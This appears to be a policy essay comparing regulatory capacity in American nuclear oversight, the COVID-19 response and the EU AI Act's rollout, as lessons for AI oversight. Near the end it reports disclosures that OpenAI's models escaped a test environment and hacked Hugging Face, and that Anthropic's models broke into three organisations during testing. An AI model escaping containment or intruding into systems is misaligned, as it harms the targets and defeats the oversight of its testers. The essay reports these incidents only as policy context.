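Utilities bought four reactors in 1965, 20 in 1966 and 31 in 1967. Between 1965 and 1970, the AEC's regulatory staff grew by about 50%, while its licensing and inspection caseload grew by about 600%, so each employee had nearly five times as much work. The cases also became harder, because utilities were ordering reactors of 800 to 1,100 megawatts when the only operating experience came from units of about 200 megawatts or less.

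If a reactor loses its cooling water, radioactive decay keeps heating the fuel after the chain reaction stops, and the fuel can melt. In small reactors, experts trusted the containment building to hold the radioactivity, but in 1967 an AEC task force concluded that melting fuel in a large reactor might break through the building. Public safety then depended on emergency core cooling systems, which have to refill the reactor with water within about a minute. The AEC had hardly tested these systems, and it had moved money from safety research on existing designs to the breeder reactor.

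In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers at the AEC's test station in Idaho tested emergency cooling on a model core nine inches long. Steam pressure blocked the water, and about 90% of it flowed out through the simulated break without reaching the core. The tests cast doubt on the computer programs that engineers used to predict how real emergency cooling systems would behave. They did not prove that those systems would fail, because a real core was twelve feet long and differed from the model in other ways.

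The AEC tried to keep the results quiet, even withholding them from its oversight committee in Congress. In June 1971 it issued interim criteria for emergency cooling. *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission on Nuclear Reactor Safety*, an account sympathetic to the AEC's critics, points out that every reactor then operating or awaiting a licence could meet them. Walker and Wellock add that some plants would have had to lower their peak temperatures to do so.

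The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group founded at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, challenged the criteria. In January 1972 the AEC opened national hearings, which took 135 days over a year and a half. The challengers had little experience of reactor engineering, and their best evidence was internal AEC memoranda, which the agency released after the group threatened to sue under the Freedom of Information Act.

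Morris Rosen, head of the AEC branch that assessed reactor system performance, and his deputy had objected less than a month before the criteria came out. They wrote that nobody could predict the performance of emergency cooling well enough to justify issuing licences. At the hearings, a lawyer asked whether any member of the task force behind the criteria was unable to support the official testimony, and Norman Lauben reluctantly raised his hand. He explained that a 20% change in one variable, which was within measurement uncertainty, might turn an acceptable system into one that could not prevent a meltdown. The task force's chairman disagreed but conceded that Lauben understood the matter better. A metallurgist from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, whose experiments the AEC had stopped funding, read out the names of 28 colleagues who he said shared his concerns.

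These employees had struggled to get a hearing inside the AEC. Milton Shaw, who ran both reactor development and reactor safety research, admitted under questioning that his office censored safety reports, and defended this as a way to keep out speculation. The manager of the Idaho safety programme testified that the censorship inhibited free discussion. He later lost his post, although officials denied that this was a reprisal. Rosen had already lost his post in January 1972. So the AEC had much of the knowledge that a good overseer needs, but the employees who held it worked for superiors who had a programme to protect.

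In autumn 1972, while the hearings continued, the AEC told its local licensing boards to set the cooling question aside and proceed with 17 new plants. The final rule, issued in December 1973, was only slightly stricter than the interim criteria and came about seven years after the safeguards committee had pressed the AEC to study meltdowns. A federal appeals court later upheld the AEC's refusal to shut down or restrict 20 plants over the issue, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Nader v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1975). The hearings showed that qualified staff had serious doubts, but not that the plants were unsafe.

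### A separate regulator and Three Mile Island

The hearings helped discredit the AEC, but the energy crisis of 1973–74 gave Congress another reason to break it up. President Nixon asked for a new agency that could concentrate on licensing reactors and presumably do it faster. The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 gave the AEC's development work to an agency that later became part of the Department of Energy, and gave safety to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which opened in January 1975. Eighteen years earlier, Congress had considered separating the two jobs.

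On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. The instruments did not show this clearly, and the operators cut the emergency cooling to a trickle. About half the core melted, but the containment building held and very little radiation escaped. The emergency cooling had started as designed, so the accident did not confirm the fears of 1972. Regulators had concentrated on breaks in large pipes and given little attention to small faults that operators could make worse.

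President Carter appointed a commission under John Kemeny to investigate. Its *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island* found that the NRC was too preoccupied with licensing to put overall safety first. When a safety problem affected several plants, the NRC could label it "generic" and license a plant without solving it. The commission also saw evidence that the AEC's "old promotional philosophy" still influenced the NRC, even though the law had separated promoting nuclear power from regulating it.

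The Kemeny Commission blamed people and organisations more than equipment. According to Time's *Energy*, the operators' training had met the NRC's standards, which the commission considered shallow. The NRC proposed to fine the plant's owner $155,000, the most the law allowed. Similar malfunctions had occurred at other plants, but nobody had collected the reports and passed on the warning.

The NRC then tightened the training, testing and licensing of operators and promoted the use of simulators. It set up an office to review operating data from every plant. It also stationed at least two inspectors at each site, expanding an AEC trial at two sites, and the hours spent checking plants doubled by the early 1980s. These inspectors saw daily operations directly, whereas the FAA later came to depend on Boeing's employees for much of its information. Walker and Wellock, who were NRC historians,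 describe their findings on the years after 1979 as tentative. Still, the changes matched the faults that the accident had exposed, which is good evidence that a regulator can learn.

### Too close to the industry, or too strict

Critics continued to accuse the NRC of serving the industry. After a two-year investigation, the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, concluded in *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1999) that for nearly twenty years the NRC had let significant safety problems go unrepaired.

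A dispute at the Millstone plant in Connecticut gives this charge some support. NRC rules allowed the plant to move only a third of the fuel from one of its older reactors into the storage pool during refuelling. The plant had moved the whole core for years, and the NRC knew. The owner applied for permission only after employees complained. In 1996 the NRC's inspector general faulted the agency for failing to act on Millstone's problems much earlier. But an internal task force judged that the refuelling practice had low safety significance, so Millstone is better evidence of lax enforcement than of serious danger.

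Nuclear companies, by contrast, complained that the NRC regulated too heavily. In 1994 the consulting firm Towers Perrin argued in a report for the Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry group, that the NRC distracted plant managers with matters that had little to do with safety and was making nuclear power too expensive to compete. Although the report was partisan, Ivan Selin, then the NRC's chairman, partly agreed. He accepted that the agency had contributed to rising costs and might have imposed some that safety did not justify.

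Two plants in New England show how much licensing times and construction costs had grown. The owners of Yankee Rowe applied for a construction permit in 1956, received an operating licence in 1960 and spent about $39 million on a 175-megawatt plant. The owners of Seabrook applied in 1973, received their licence in 1990 and spent over $6 billion on 1,150 megawatts. Seabrook cost about 23 times as much per megawatt, before adjustment for inflation. Regulation explains only part of the difference, because Seabrook also faced lawsuits and demonstrations, and the governor of Massachusetts refused to help plan an evacuation.

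The timing also weakens the argument that the NRC stopped construction. Utilities ordered no new reactors after 1978, the year before the Three Mile Island accident led to stricter rules. In the nine years after August 1980, the NRC gave full-power licences to more than 40 reactors that had already been ordered. Stricter rules may still have discouraged orders earlier in the 1970s and prevented a later recovery. Broadband Breakfast's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Overhauls Licensing Framework* (2026) cites a count of only two plants approved under the 1989 rules, but that count also depends on how many applications the NRC received.

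The two criticisms are compatible, because a regulator can demand a lot of paperwork and still miss serious problems. After Three Mile Island, the number of inspection procedures more than doubled, and resident inspectors had trouble finishing them on schedule. In the 1990s, the South Texas plant had a long shutdown after repeated trouble with its emergency systems. The NRC then found signs of many of the problems in its own earlier inspection reports.

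### The executive order of 2025

Congress responded to complaints that the NRC was too strict by telling it in 2019 to develop new licensing rules and passing a bipartisan law in 2024 to speed up new reactors. President Trump went much further. NPR's *Trump tightens control of independent agency overseeing nuclear safety* (May 2025) reported that the NRC now had to send new reactor safety rules to the White House, which could edit them.

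On 23 May 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which ordered a "wholesale revision" of the NRC's regulations, set deadlines for licensing decisions and told the agency to reconsider its radiation standards. In June the White House dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic appointee whose term as a commissioner ran until 2029. Soon afterwards, the head of the administration's cost-cutting team at the NRC caused alarm by reportedly saying he expected the agency to "rubberstamp" reactor designs that the Department of Energy had already approved.

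Allison Macfarlane, who chaired the NRC from 2012 to 2014, told NPR that the White House review meant "the end of the independence of the agency" and would make Americans less safe. Stein replies in *Understanding the NRC Independence Debate* that the NRC was never wholly independent of the rest of the government. He thinks it must be independent of the industry and able to carry out its legal duties, and he notes that only the commissioners can issue reactor licences. The distinction between independence from government and from industry is sound, but it is less reassuring when the White House wants more reactors built quickly. The 1974 act took the job of promoting nuclear power away from the regulator, but pressure from the president can bring that role back without any change to the act.

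The NRC's new rules have followed quickly. In March 2026 the NRC approved an alternative licensing route for advanced reactors, about seven years after Congress asked for one. The rule drops the phrase "as low as reasonably achievable", the old standard for radiation exposure (Campbell 2026, *Navigating Nuclear*). In October the NRC finalised a rule that lets companies reuse data from reactors tested by the energy and defence departments. The agency says it will still review each design independently, and after public objections it added a passage clarifying that the rule does not alter safety standards.

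Two rule changes in November affect the channels through which doubts about emergency cooling once came out. A rule of 3 November sets strict deadlines for contested licensing hearings. According to National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026), it also codifies a common practice of leaving certain internal communications out of the documents that parties must disclose. On 17 November the NRC published a rule that narrows the work of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the panel that had pressed the AEC about meltdowns. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026) reports that the committee would no longer regularly review safety research and would lose its right to recommend new rules and get an answer within 90 days. The committee's chairman supported the rule, which takes effect on 1 February 2027 unless the NRC receives significant objections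 by 17 December.

The NRC is also losing staff. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD data* reports unusually high attrition and a White House budget proposal to cut nearly 200 more full-time staff. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May 2026 that the NRC had lost its most experienced employees and that interns and fellows would replace them. If the order brings in the applications it aims for, the NRC could repeat the late-1960s mismatch between applications and staff. It can still refuse a licence, and it is too early to know whether its reviews have become less thorough. But by the end of 2026 it had fewer experienced staff and less protection from the White House than two years earlier.

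### What carries over to AI

In 1946 the American government owned the laboratories, the data and the fuel, and it could decide when to let companies in. Private companies built frontier AI and employ most of the people who understand it, and most of the advanced chips used to train it are privately owned. A government that wants to oversee these companies has to recruit from the same small pool of specialists or rely on what the companies report. The nuclear case therefore shows that a state can be strong when a technology first arrives, but that strength came from government ownership, and governments did not develop AI that way. A government-run project of the kind Aschenbrenner forecasts would bring the expertise into government, but it would also recreate the AEC's conflict between promoting a technology and regulating it.

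That conflict is the part of the analogy that applies best to AI, because it depends on what an agency has to achieve and hardly at all on the technology. It could arise for the American AI testing institute, which is part of the Commerce Department, because the department also promotes the industry. The AEC's caseload is relevant too, because a boom in private reactor orders overwhelmed the agency even though it started with unusual expertise.

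The AEC's internal doubts became public in a way that would be harder to reproduce with AI. The people who raised doubts in 1972 worked for the government or its laboratories, and their memos were government records that outsiders could sue to obtain. An AI developer's safety memos belong to the company, and freedom-of-information law does not cover them unless the company has given them to the government.

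## The COVID-19 pandemic as a test of emergency capacity

Regulators of aircraft and reactors had years to learn between accidents, but governments had only weeks to respond to COVID-19 in early 2020. They had some warning, because experts had long expected a pandemic and researchers had published scores of each country's readiness two months before the first reports from Wuhan. The pandemic therefore shows whether anyone can measure readiness in advance, how quickly a state can build capacity under pressure, and how much of that capacity survives afterwards.

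### Scoring countries before the pandemic

*Global Health Security Index* (Cameron, Nuzzo and colleagues, 2019) assessed 195 countries for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American security organisation, and Johns Hopkins University. The researchers used 140 questions in six categories: preventing outbreaks, detecting them, responding, treating the sick, complying with international norms, and the risk environment, which includes politics and infrastructure. Some questions asked whether a country had tested its capacities in an exercise or a real event. The researchers used only published information. They invited every government to check the data, and 16 did.

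The average score was 40.2 out of 100, and the authors concluded that no country was fully prepared. The United States came first with 83.5, followed by the United Kingdom with 77.9.

Early comparisons suggested that countries rated as better prepared had done worse. Abbey, Khalifa and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Health Security Index is not predictive of coronavirus pandemic responses*, ranked 36 mostly rich countries by their cases, deaths, tests and recoveries up to 15 May 2020. The United States came 32nd and the United Kingdom 35th. New Zealand came first, though the index had placed it only 35th in the world. Across the 36 countries, those ranked higher on the index tended to rank lower on performance (a rank correlation of −0.41, on a scale from −1 to 1). The data were rough, however, with recovery rates of 124% for New Zealand and below 1% for the United Kingdom.

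Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*, found a weak positive correlation (0.31) between a country's score and its deaths per million up to 1 July 2020. In a model that included the share of people aged 65 and above, the score predicted almost nothing, while each extra percentage point in that share was associated with about 10% more deaths. The score also did not explain how soon countries found their first case, which depended mainly on how many infected travellers were likely to arrive from China.

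Other studies found similar results. In *The Global Health Security Index and Its Role*, Prasiska, Osei and colleagues (2025) reviewed 20 studies, 12 of which examined mortality. Seven of the 12 found that countries with higher scores on the index had higher mortality. Three found the opposite, including one that found both patterns at different stages of the pandemic.

Such comparisons can mislead for two reasons. A country with good laboratories and records counts more of its deaths, and rich countries, which tend to score well, also have older populations. Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, tried to correct for both in 183 countries. They replaced reported COVID-19 deaths with estimates of excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, meaning deaths above the number expected in normal times. To adjust for age, they divided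 each country's excess deaths by the number it would have had if its people had died of COVID-19 at the American rate for their age. A ratio of 1 means a country did as well as the United States, given the age of its people.

The correlation between index score and excess mortality was 0.11 before the age adjustment, statistically indistinguishable from zero, and −0.39 after it. With national income held constant, a score five points higher was associated with a mortality ratio 0.21 lower. The worldwide average ratio was 1.79, so a ten-point difference in score corresponds to almost a quarter of the average.

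A related analysis, *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness*, shows the effect of each correction separately. At 300 days after a country's first case, a 10% higher preparedness score was associated with 3% more reported deaths. After adjusting for unreported deaths, it was associated with 7% fewer deaths, and after also adjusting for age, 10% fewer. Only the last figure was distinguishable from zero, and only barely. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, found that across the major EU countries and the United Kingdom, the correlation between score and death rate moved from 0.52 early in the pandemic to −0.55 by July 2021.

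These re-analyses did not vindicate the index. The 183-country study was co-written by people who had led the index, and its result disappeared when they used excess-death estimates from the World Health Organization or The Economist. *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues, 2022) also corrected for age and under-reporting, in 177 countries up to September 2021. It found no meaningful link between preparedness indices and either infection rates or deaths per infection. Trust was a better predictor. If the relationship is causal, which the study's method cannot establish, raising people's trust in one another to Denmark's level everywhere would have prevented about 40% of infections.

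In *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) suggest why the results conflict. Across 59 countries, those with higher index scores had lower excess mortality in 2020 and 2021, but the link was weaker within the group of advanced economies and within the group of emerging economies. The index may mostly distinguish countries with money and sound institutions from countries without them.

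In the 183-country study, general government effectiveness had the strongest correlation with low mortality (−0.60), while the indicator for emergency response operations had almost none (−0.03). Within the United States, *State-level public health preparedness indices as predictors of COVID-19 mortality outcomes* (Boyce, 2023) found mostly no link between states' preparedness scores and their deaths in 2020.

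The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Risky Business* blog answered critics by pointing to weaknesses that the index had recorded. The United States ranked 175th of 195 on access to healthcare and scored zero on public confidence in government. That is a fair defence of the questionnaire, but the United States still came first overall. Anyone who judges AI oversight by adding up a testing institute's staff, budget and powers could similarly overrate it.

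### The failure of the first test kits

The index gave the United States 98.2 out of 100 for detection, the highest score in the world, yet detection was the first thing to fail. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, had already begun developing a test when doctors diagnosed the first American case on 20 January 2020. It sent kits to public health laboratories in early February. When the laboratories checked them, a control sample that should have been negative came out positive. The CDC learned of the problem around 8 February, according to *Summary of the Findings* (2020), a review by its parent agency, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS).

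The review concluded that one of the kit's three reagents was probably contaminated. The test was so sensitive that one person could have caused this by walking from an area with positive control material into one where colleagues were handling reagents. BuzzFeed News reported that the CDC, in its hurry, had assembled two critical parts of the test in the same facility. It also found evidence that a larger laboratory might have been responsible, rather than the small, underfunded one the review blamed. It reported in *The CDC Blames Contamination And Design Flaws* that CDC scientists later identified a design flaw as well.

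Mistakes like the flaw in the CDC's first COVID-19 test kit are normal in a rush, and laboratories caught this one before any patient got a wrong result, but the delay caused harm. NPR's *CDC Report* found that officials knew the test was flawed when they released it. Jennifer Rakeman, a public laboratory official, said that her laboratory then waited another month. In *CDC's Internal Control Weaknesses Led to Its Initial COVID-19 Test Kit Failure* (2023), the HHS inspector general blamed weak internal controls but noted that the CDC had a working kit within two months of China publishing the virus's genome.

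The law made the country unusually dependent on that one kit. After HHS declared a public health emergency on 31 January, laboratories that had designed their own tests needed emergency authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to use them. The FDA relaxed this rule on 29 February. For most of February, then, the government's legal powers hindered its own response by restricting alternatives to a kit that did not work.

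### What waiting costs when a threat doubles

Without tests, officials had to judge the epidemic by serious illnesses and deaths, which lag behind infections. Suppose infections double every three days, one infected person in a hundred dies, and death comes three weeks after infection. The first death implies about 100 infections three weeks earlier. Infections have doubled seven times since, to about 12,800. If the government needs twelve days to agree on a measure and apply it, infections double four more times, to about 205,000.

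More generally, if harm appears *L* days after its cause and the cause doubles every *d* days, the cause has grown by a factor of 2^(*L*/*d*) by the time anyone sees the harm. If the government in this example acted in six days instead of twelve, it would face about 51,000 infections, a quarter as many. But a test that detected infections within three days would save eighteen days, or six doublings. The month that Rakeman's laboratory spent waiting allowed ten doublings, roughly a thousandfold increase if nothing slowed the virus.

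Real epidemics grow less regularly, because frightened people stay at home. The calculation also applies to AI only for harms that build up unseen while their cause spreads, such as the misuse of a new capability. For those harms, evaluating a model before its release helps in the same way as testing for infections, by letting a government act on the cause while it is still small.

### Why the vaccine programme succeeded

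On 15 May 2020 the Trump administration announced Operation Warp Speed, a joint programme of the Department of Health and Human Services and the Department of Defense to develop, manufacture and distribute vaccines. It aimed to deliver 300 million doses, with the first available by January 2021. Congress had provided almost $10 billion for it. Moncef Slaoui, a former drug company executive, ran the scientific side, and Gustave Perna, an Army general, ran the logistics.

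The programme supported six vaccines based on three technologies. It paid for manufacturing while trials were still running, knowing that the government would throw the doses away if a vaccine failed. In May it promised AstraZeneca up to $1.2 billion for 300 million doses. In July it agreed to pay Pfizer and BioNTech $1.95 billion for 100 million doses, but only if the FDA authorised the vaccine and the companies delivered. In August it bought 100 million doses from Moderna for about $1.5 billion, on top of almost $1 billion for development.

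The FDA authorised the Pfizer vaccine on 11 December 2020, eleven months after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome, and authorised Moderna's a week later. The mumps vaccine of the 1960s, usually considered the fastest before then, took about four years to develop.

HHS was responsible for both the CDC's test kits and Warp Speed, so the difference in results can't be explained simply by one department being better than another. The CDC relied on a single design that it produced itself, whereas Warp Speed backed several vaccines and expected some to fail. Sanofi and GSK had to delay theirs in December 2020 after it gave a weak response in older adults, and AstraZeneca never obtained American authorisation for its vaccine. A programme that had backed only those companies would have delivered no vaccines in 2020.

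Warp Speed also relied on existing institutions and research. Congress had created an agency in 2006 to fund the development of medical countermeasures, and its staff already knew how to write the necessary contracts. Government scientists had studied coronavirus vaccines for years and were working with Moderna before the pandemic. This supports Winter and Bullock's premise that institutions take years to build. In a few months, the government built only a way to coordinate and pay for capacity that already existed, much of it in private companies.

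Money for vaccines did not help where that capacity was missing. The administration wanted to vaccinate 20 million people by the end of December, but only about 2.8 million had received a dose by December 30. Giving people the vaccine depended largely on state and local health departments, which had little federal money for it until Congress approved more than $8 billion at the end of the month.

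An AI regulator could copy the vaccine programme's practice of funding several candidates at once, for instance by paying several outside groups to develop evaluations. It would have more trouble copying the programme's relationship with industry. Vaccine companies and the government both wanted a working vaccine, and a large purchase order was enough to secure the companies' cooperation. A frontier developer may not want the government to find a reason to stop its next release, and a regulator that buys its expertise from developers risks depending on them as the FAA depended on Boeing.

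### Whether emergency powers last

The American economist Robert Higgs argued in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) that emergencies make governments permanently larger, through what he called a ratchet. In a crisis the public demands action, and the government takes on new powers and spending. Afterwards it gives up some of them but never returns to its earlier path, because agencies and their beneficiaries defend their gains, courts have accepted new precedents and people have become used to a more active state. One of his examples is a 1917 law against trading with the enemy, which President Roosevelt used in 1933 to close the country's banks in peacetime.

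If Higgs is right, the worry about emergency politics, including the 2026 emergency measures on AI, is that governments will keep too much power after a shock. One part of the pandemic record supports him. In March 2020 the CDC issued a public health order that let border officials expel migrants without the usual process. The government used it more than two million times under two presidents. When the CDC tried to end the order in 2022, a federal court stopped it, and it lasted until May 2023, long after most other restrictions had ended.

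Legislatures, voters and courts limited the powers that governments had used against the disease itself. By September 2021, Kaiser Health News had counted at least 26 states with new laws that permanently weakened public health authority. Ohio's legislature overrode the governor's veto to give itself the power to cancel health orders. Pennsylvania voters amended the state constitution so that an emergency declaration ends after 21 days unless the legislature extends it. The Supreme Court ended a federal ban on evictions in August 2021 and blocked a vaccinate-or-test rule for large employers in January 2022.

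Supporters of these laws had a reasonable argument. Some governors had ruled by emergency order for more than a year, and requiring a legislature's consent restores the deliberation lost in an emergency. But many of the limits apply to any future outbreak, including one far deadlier than COVID-19, in which three weeks would be a long time to wait for a vote.

Public health funding and staffing followed what Cameron and colleagues had called, before the pandemic, a "perpetual cycle of panic and neglect". Kaiser Health News and the Associated Press found in 2020 that state spending on public health had fallen by 16% per person since 2010. Large amounts of emergency funding followed, but Jonathon Leider and colleagues estimated in *Health Affairs* in 2023 that nearly half of state and local public health employees had left their agencies between 2017 and 2021.

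Larger federal cuts came in 2025. In March, HHS moved to withdraw about $11.4 billion in pandemic-era grants, though courts blocked part of this in states that sued. Later that month it announced 10,000 job cuts, including about 2,400 at the CDC, though it eventually brought back several hundred CDC employees. In August it cancelled 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. Warp Speed's two quickest successes were mRNA vaccines. In January 2026 the United States left the World Health Organization.

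### Learning from a first shock

South Korea shows that a first shock can lead to lasting improvement. In 2015 it mishandled an outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus disease, which killed 38 people there. The government then changed the law so it could authorise new tests quickly in an emergency, and strengthened its powers to trace contacts. It approved its first commercial COVID-19 test on 4 February 2020, days before American laboratories found that theirs did not work. South Korea came third of the 36 countries that Abbey and colleagues compared.

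The American government's scientists and contractors also learned from COVID-19 that they can produce a vaccine within a year, and budget cuts do not immediately erase that knowledge. But by 2026 several states had less authority to respond to an outbreak than in 2019, and the CDC had lost many of its staff.

The aviation and nuclear disasters had left American regulators stronger. One likely reason the pandemic did not is that the response burdened far more people. Stricter rules for aircraft or reactors fell mainly on a few companies, whereas pandemic measures closed schools and businesses and restricted almost everyone's behavior, which gave millions of people a grievance against the officials responsible. An AI emergency in which governments restricted a handful of developers would be more like the aviation case, although those developers could lobby hard afterwards. If governments instead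 cut off services that much of the public relied on at work, they should expect a reaction more like the one in 2021.

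## The European Union's AI Act, 2021 to 2026

American regulators of aircraft and reactors gained many of their powers after accidents, but the European Union passed its AI Act before any comparable AI accident. The Act is therefore a test of whether starting early lets a government avoid the usual regulatory lag. It is the most ambitious AI law so far and applies directly in all 27 member states. The European Commission, the EU's executive arm, enforces the rules for the most capable models through its AI Office.

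### A product law meets ChatGPT

In April 2021 the Commission proposed a law modelled on European product safety rules. It sorted AI systems by purpose. A few purposes, such as social scoring, would be illegal. Others, including recruitment, credit decisions and medical devices, would count as high-risk, so the company selling the system would have to manage its risks, document it and make human oversight possible. Most other systems would face few duties or none.

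This approach suits a program that screens job applications, because its maker knows what customers will do with it, but not a general-purpose model, which can draft a letter, write software or explain a chemical reaction. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, nineteen months after the proposal, and the draft's categories hardly covered it. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the EU scrambling in 2023 to adapt the law to generative models. France, Germany and Italy resisted binding duties on the developers, partly to protect young European companies, but in December 2023 negotiators agreed on a separate chapter for general-purpose models. The Next Web credits the law with anticipating such models, which is fair to the final text but not to the 2021 proposal.

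The Act took more than three years to pass, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *The closing window for AI governance*. It entered into force in August 2024. Its bans began to apply in February 2025, and its duties on providers of general-purpose models in August 2025. The Commission gained the power to enforce those duties in August 2026.

### How the rules for general-purpose models work

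Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content used for training. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning those that could cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes this risk when a model's training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or elementary calculations. Ten thousand chips, each performing a million billion calculations a second, would reach that total in about twelve days.

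A fixed threshold covers different models as the technology changes. The Centre for Future Generations cites estimates by Epoch AI, a research group, that developers use four to five times as much computing for training each year and that algorithms become about three times more efficient. If both trends hold, more models will pass 10^25 each year. But by August 2026 a developer could use about a ninth of the computing to match a model that only just reached the threshold in August 2024, and so stay below it. The threshold also doesn't capture gains from computing used while a model runs. The Act lets the Commission correct for these problems by designating smaller models that pose a systemic risk or by amending the threshold without a new law.

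Providers of models with systemic risk must evaluate the models, assess and reduce their risks, keep them secure and report serious incidents. The Commission's guidance names four risks: help with biological and similar attacks, loss of control over a model, cyberattacks and large-scale manipulation. CSIS finds that the EU rules cover more models, more risks and a wider set of harms than any American state law.

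Most of the practical detail is in a code of practice that the AI Office published in July 2025, weeks before the duties began. Signing it is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act. Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign.

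The Commission can enforce the rules in steps, starting with requests for documents and other information. If the answers are insufficient, it can evaluate the model itself, as Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains. If it has serious and well-founded grounds to suspect a systemic risk, it can order more safeguards or make the company restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum for a company with an annual turnover of €20 billion would be €600 million, while Boeing's 2015 settlement with the FAA cost it $12 million.

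### Legislative time and AI progress

METR, an American organisation that tests AI models, measures their capability by the length of the tasks they can complete. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, runs models on the same tasks, and estimates the task length, in human working time, at which a model fails half the time. That length doubled about every 207 days between 2019 and 2025. In 2026 Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute reported faster growth, with a doubling roughly every four months.

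In the 24 months between the Act's entry into force and its enforcement, the length of tasks that models could handle would double about three and a half times at the older rate, growing about 11-fold. At the faster rate, it would double six times, growing 64-fold.

| Interval | Length | Growth in task length, doubling every 207 days | Growth in task length, doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
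| Entry into force to enforcement powers | 24 months | 11-fold | 64-fold |
| Duties on model providers to enforcement powers | 12 months | 3.4-fold | 8-fold |
| Postponement of most high-risk duties | 16 months | 5-fold | 16-fold |
| Enforcement powers to first information requests | 22 days | 1.1-fold | 1.1-fold |

Growth over the 24 months was probably between the two figures, because the older rate includes several slower years and the newer one describes recent models. At either rate, almost all of the lag came before the Commission had its powers, as it did with American aviation before 1926.

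The longer a model can work alone, the more it can do before anyone checks on it, including things its developer did not intend. Testing also becomes more expensive, because an evaluator who wants to know whether a model can do a day's work needs a day-long task and someone able to judge the result. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, has said that models are now so advanced that assessing them is getting harder and takes more expertise and time, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*.

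The 64-fold increase in task length mainly shows how quickly evidence about AI goes out of date. Negotiators settled the rules for general-purpose models in December 2023, so the models they had known were at least 32 months old by the time the Commission could enforce those rules. The increase doesn't mean that the AI Office needs 64 times as many inspectors. METR's tasks come mostly from software work, and a model that fails half the time is too unreliable for many uses. The measure also leaves out how many companies there are to oversee, how good their safeguards are and how honestly they answer questions. Checking a company's copyright policy takes about as long whether its model is strong or weak.

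### The AI Office and its staff

The Commission planned for more than 140 staff when it launched the AI Office in 2024, according to BABL AI's *European Commission Establishes AI Office to Lead in Safe and Trustworthy AI*. That December the office had about 85. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament who had worked on the Act, called it massively understaffed. Voss (2024), in *Getting serious about AI rules*, counted about 30 people working specifically on the Act and wanted more than 200 in the two units responsible for it by the end of 2025.

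The office did not come close to that. In a 2026 reply to Parliament, Virkkunen said it had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in the AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds (Agence Europe, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). Press counts of the safety unit at the start of enforcement were slightly lower, at 35 to 37.

The office is still growing. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reported that the office was adding 38 people. Forkast describes a recruitment drive for 40 contract staff that would bring the total to about 165, which suggests that Forkast used an older official figure of about 125. Adding 38 to Virkkunen's figure gives about 180. Even so, eight think tanks have asked for 160 enforcement staff by 2030, more than four times the size of the safety unit when enforcement began.

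The AI Office struggles to hire partly because EU pay scales are rigid and AI companies offer far more, as Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis* points out. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* adds that few Europeans have the right expertise, and that many who have it move to the United States or prefer cities such as London and Paris to Brussels. The office's safety unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 to the end of 2025, according to tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*. In January 2026 the Commission appointed Matthieu Delescluse to the post, an experienced official with a doctorate in neuroscience and a career largely in telecoms policy.

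If the whole office grew from 85 people in December 2024 to about 145 in August 2026, its staff was doubling roughly every 25 months. By the formula for relative capacity, the office's capacity rose relative to its work only if that work was doubling more slowly than its staff. The Commission sent its first safety questions to about ten companies, so the unit had roughly four people for each. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had 24 engineers for that one company and still depended on Boeing's staff.

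### The first months of enforcement

Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the AI Office could only engage with providers informally for the first year of the duties. The Commission's powers began on 2 August 2026. The first serious test came shortly before then, in July, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Days later, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken into three organisations during testing.

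The Commission used them within weeks. Mätzler, who represents model providers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the first formal requests went out on 24 August. Mondaq gives the date as 29 August, but 24 August is more likely because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* had reported the requests by the 26th.

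One set of requests concerned security, external testing and how companies monitor their models after release. The other, on copyright and training data, went to about 20 companies by Virkkunen's count, or more than 30 by Mondaq's. On 11 September a Commission spokesman said it was "high time" for AI providers to get their house in order. He mentioned the power to withdraw or recall models (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

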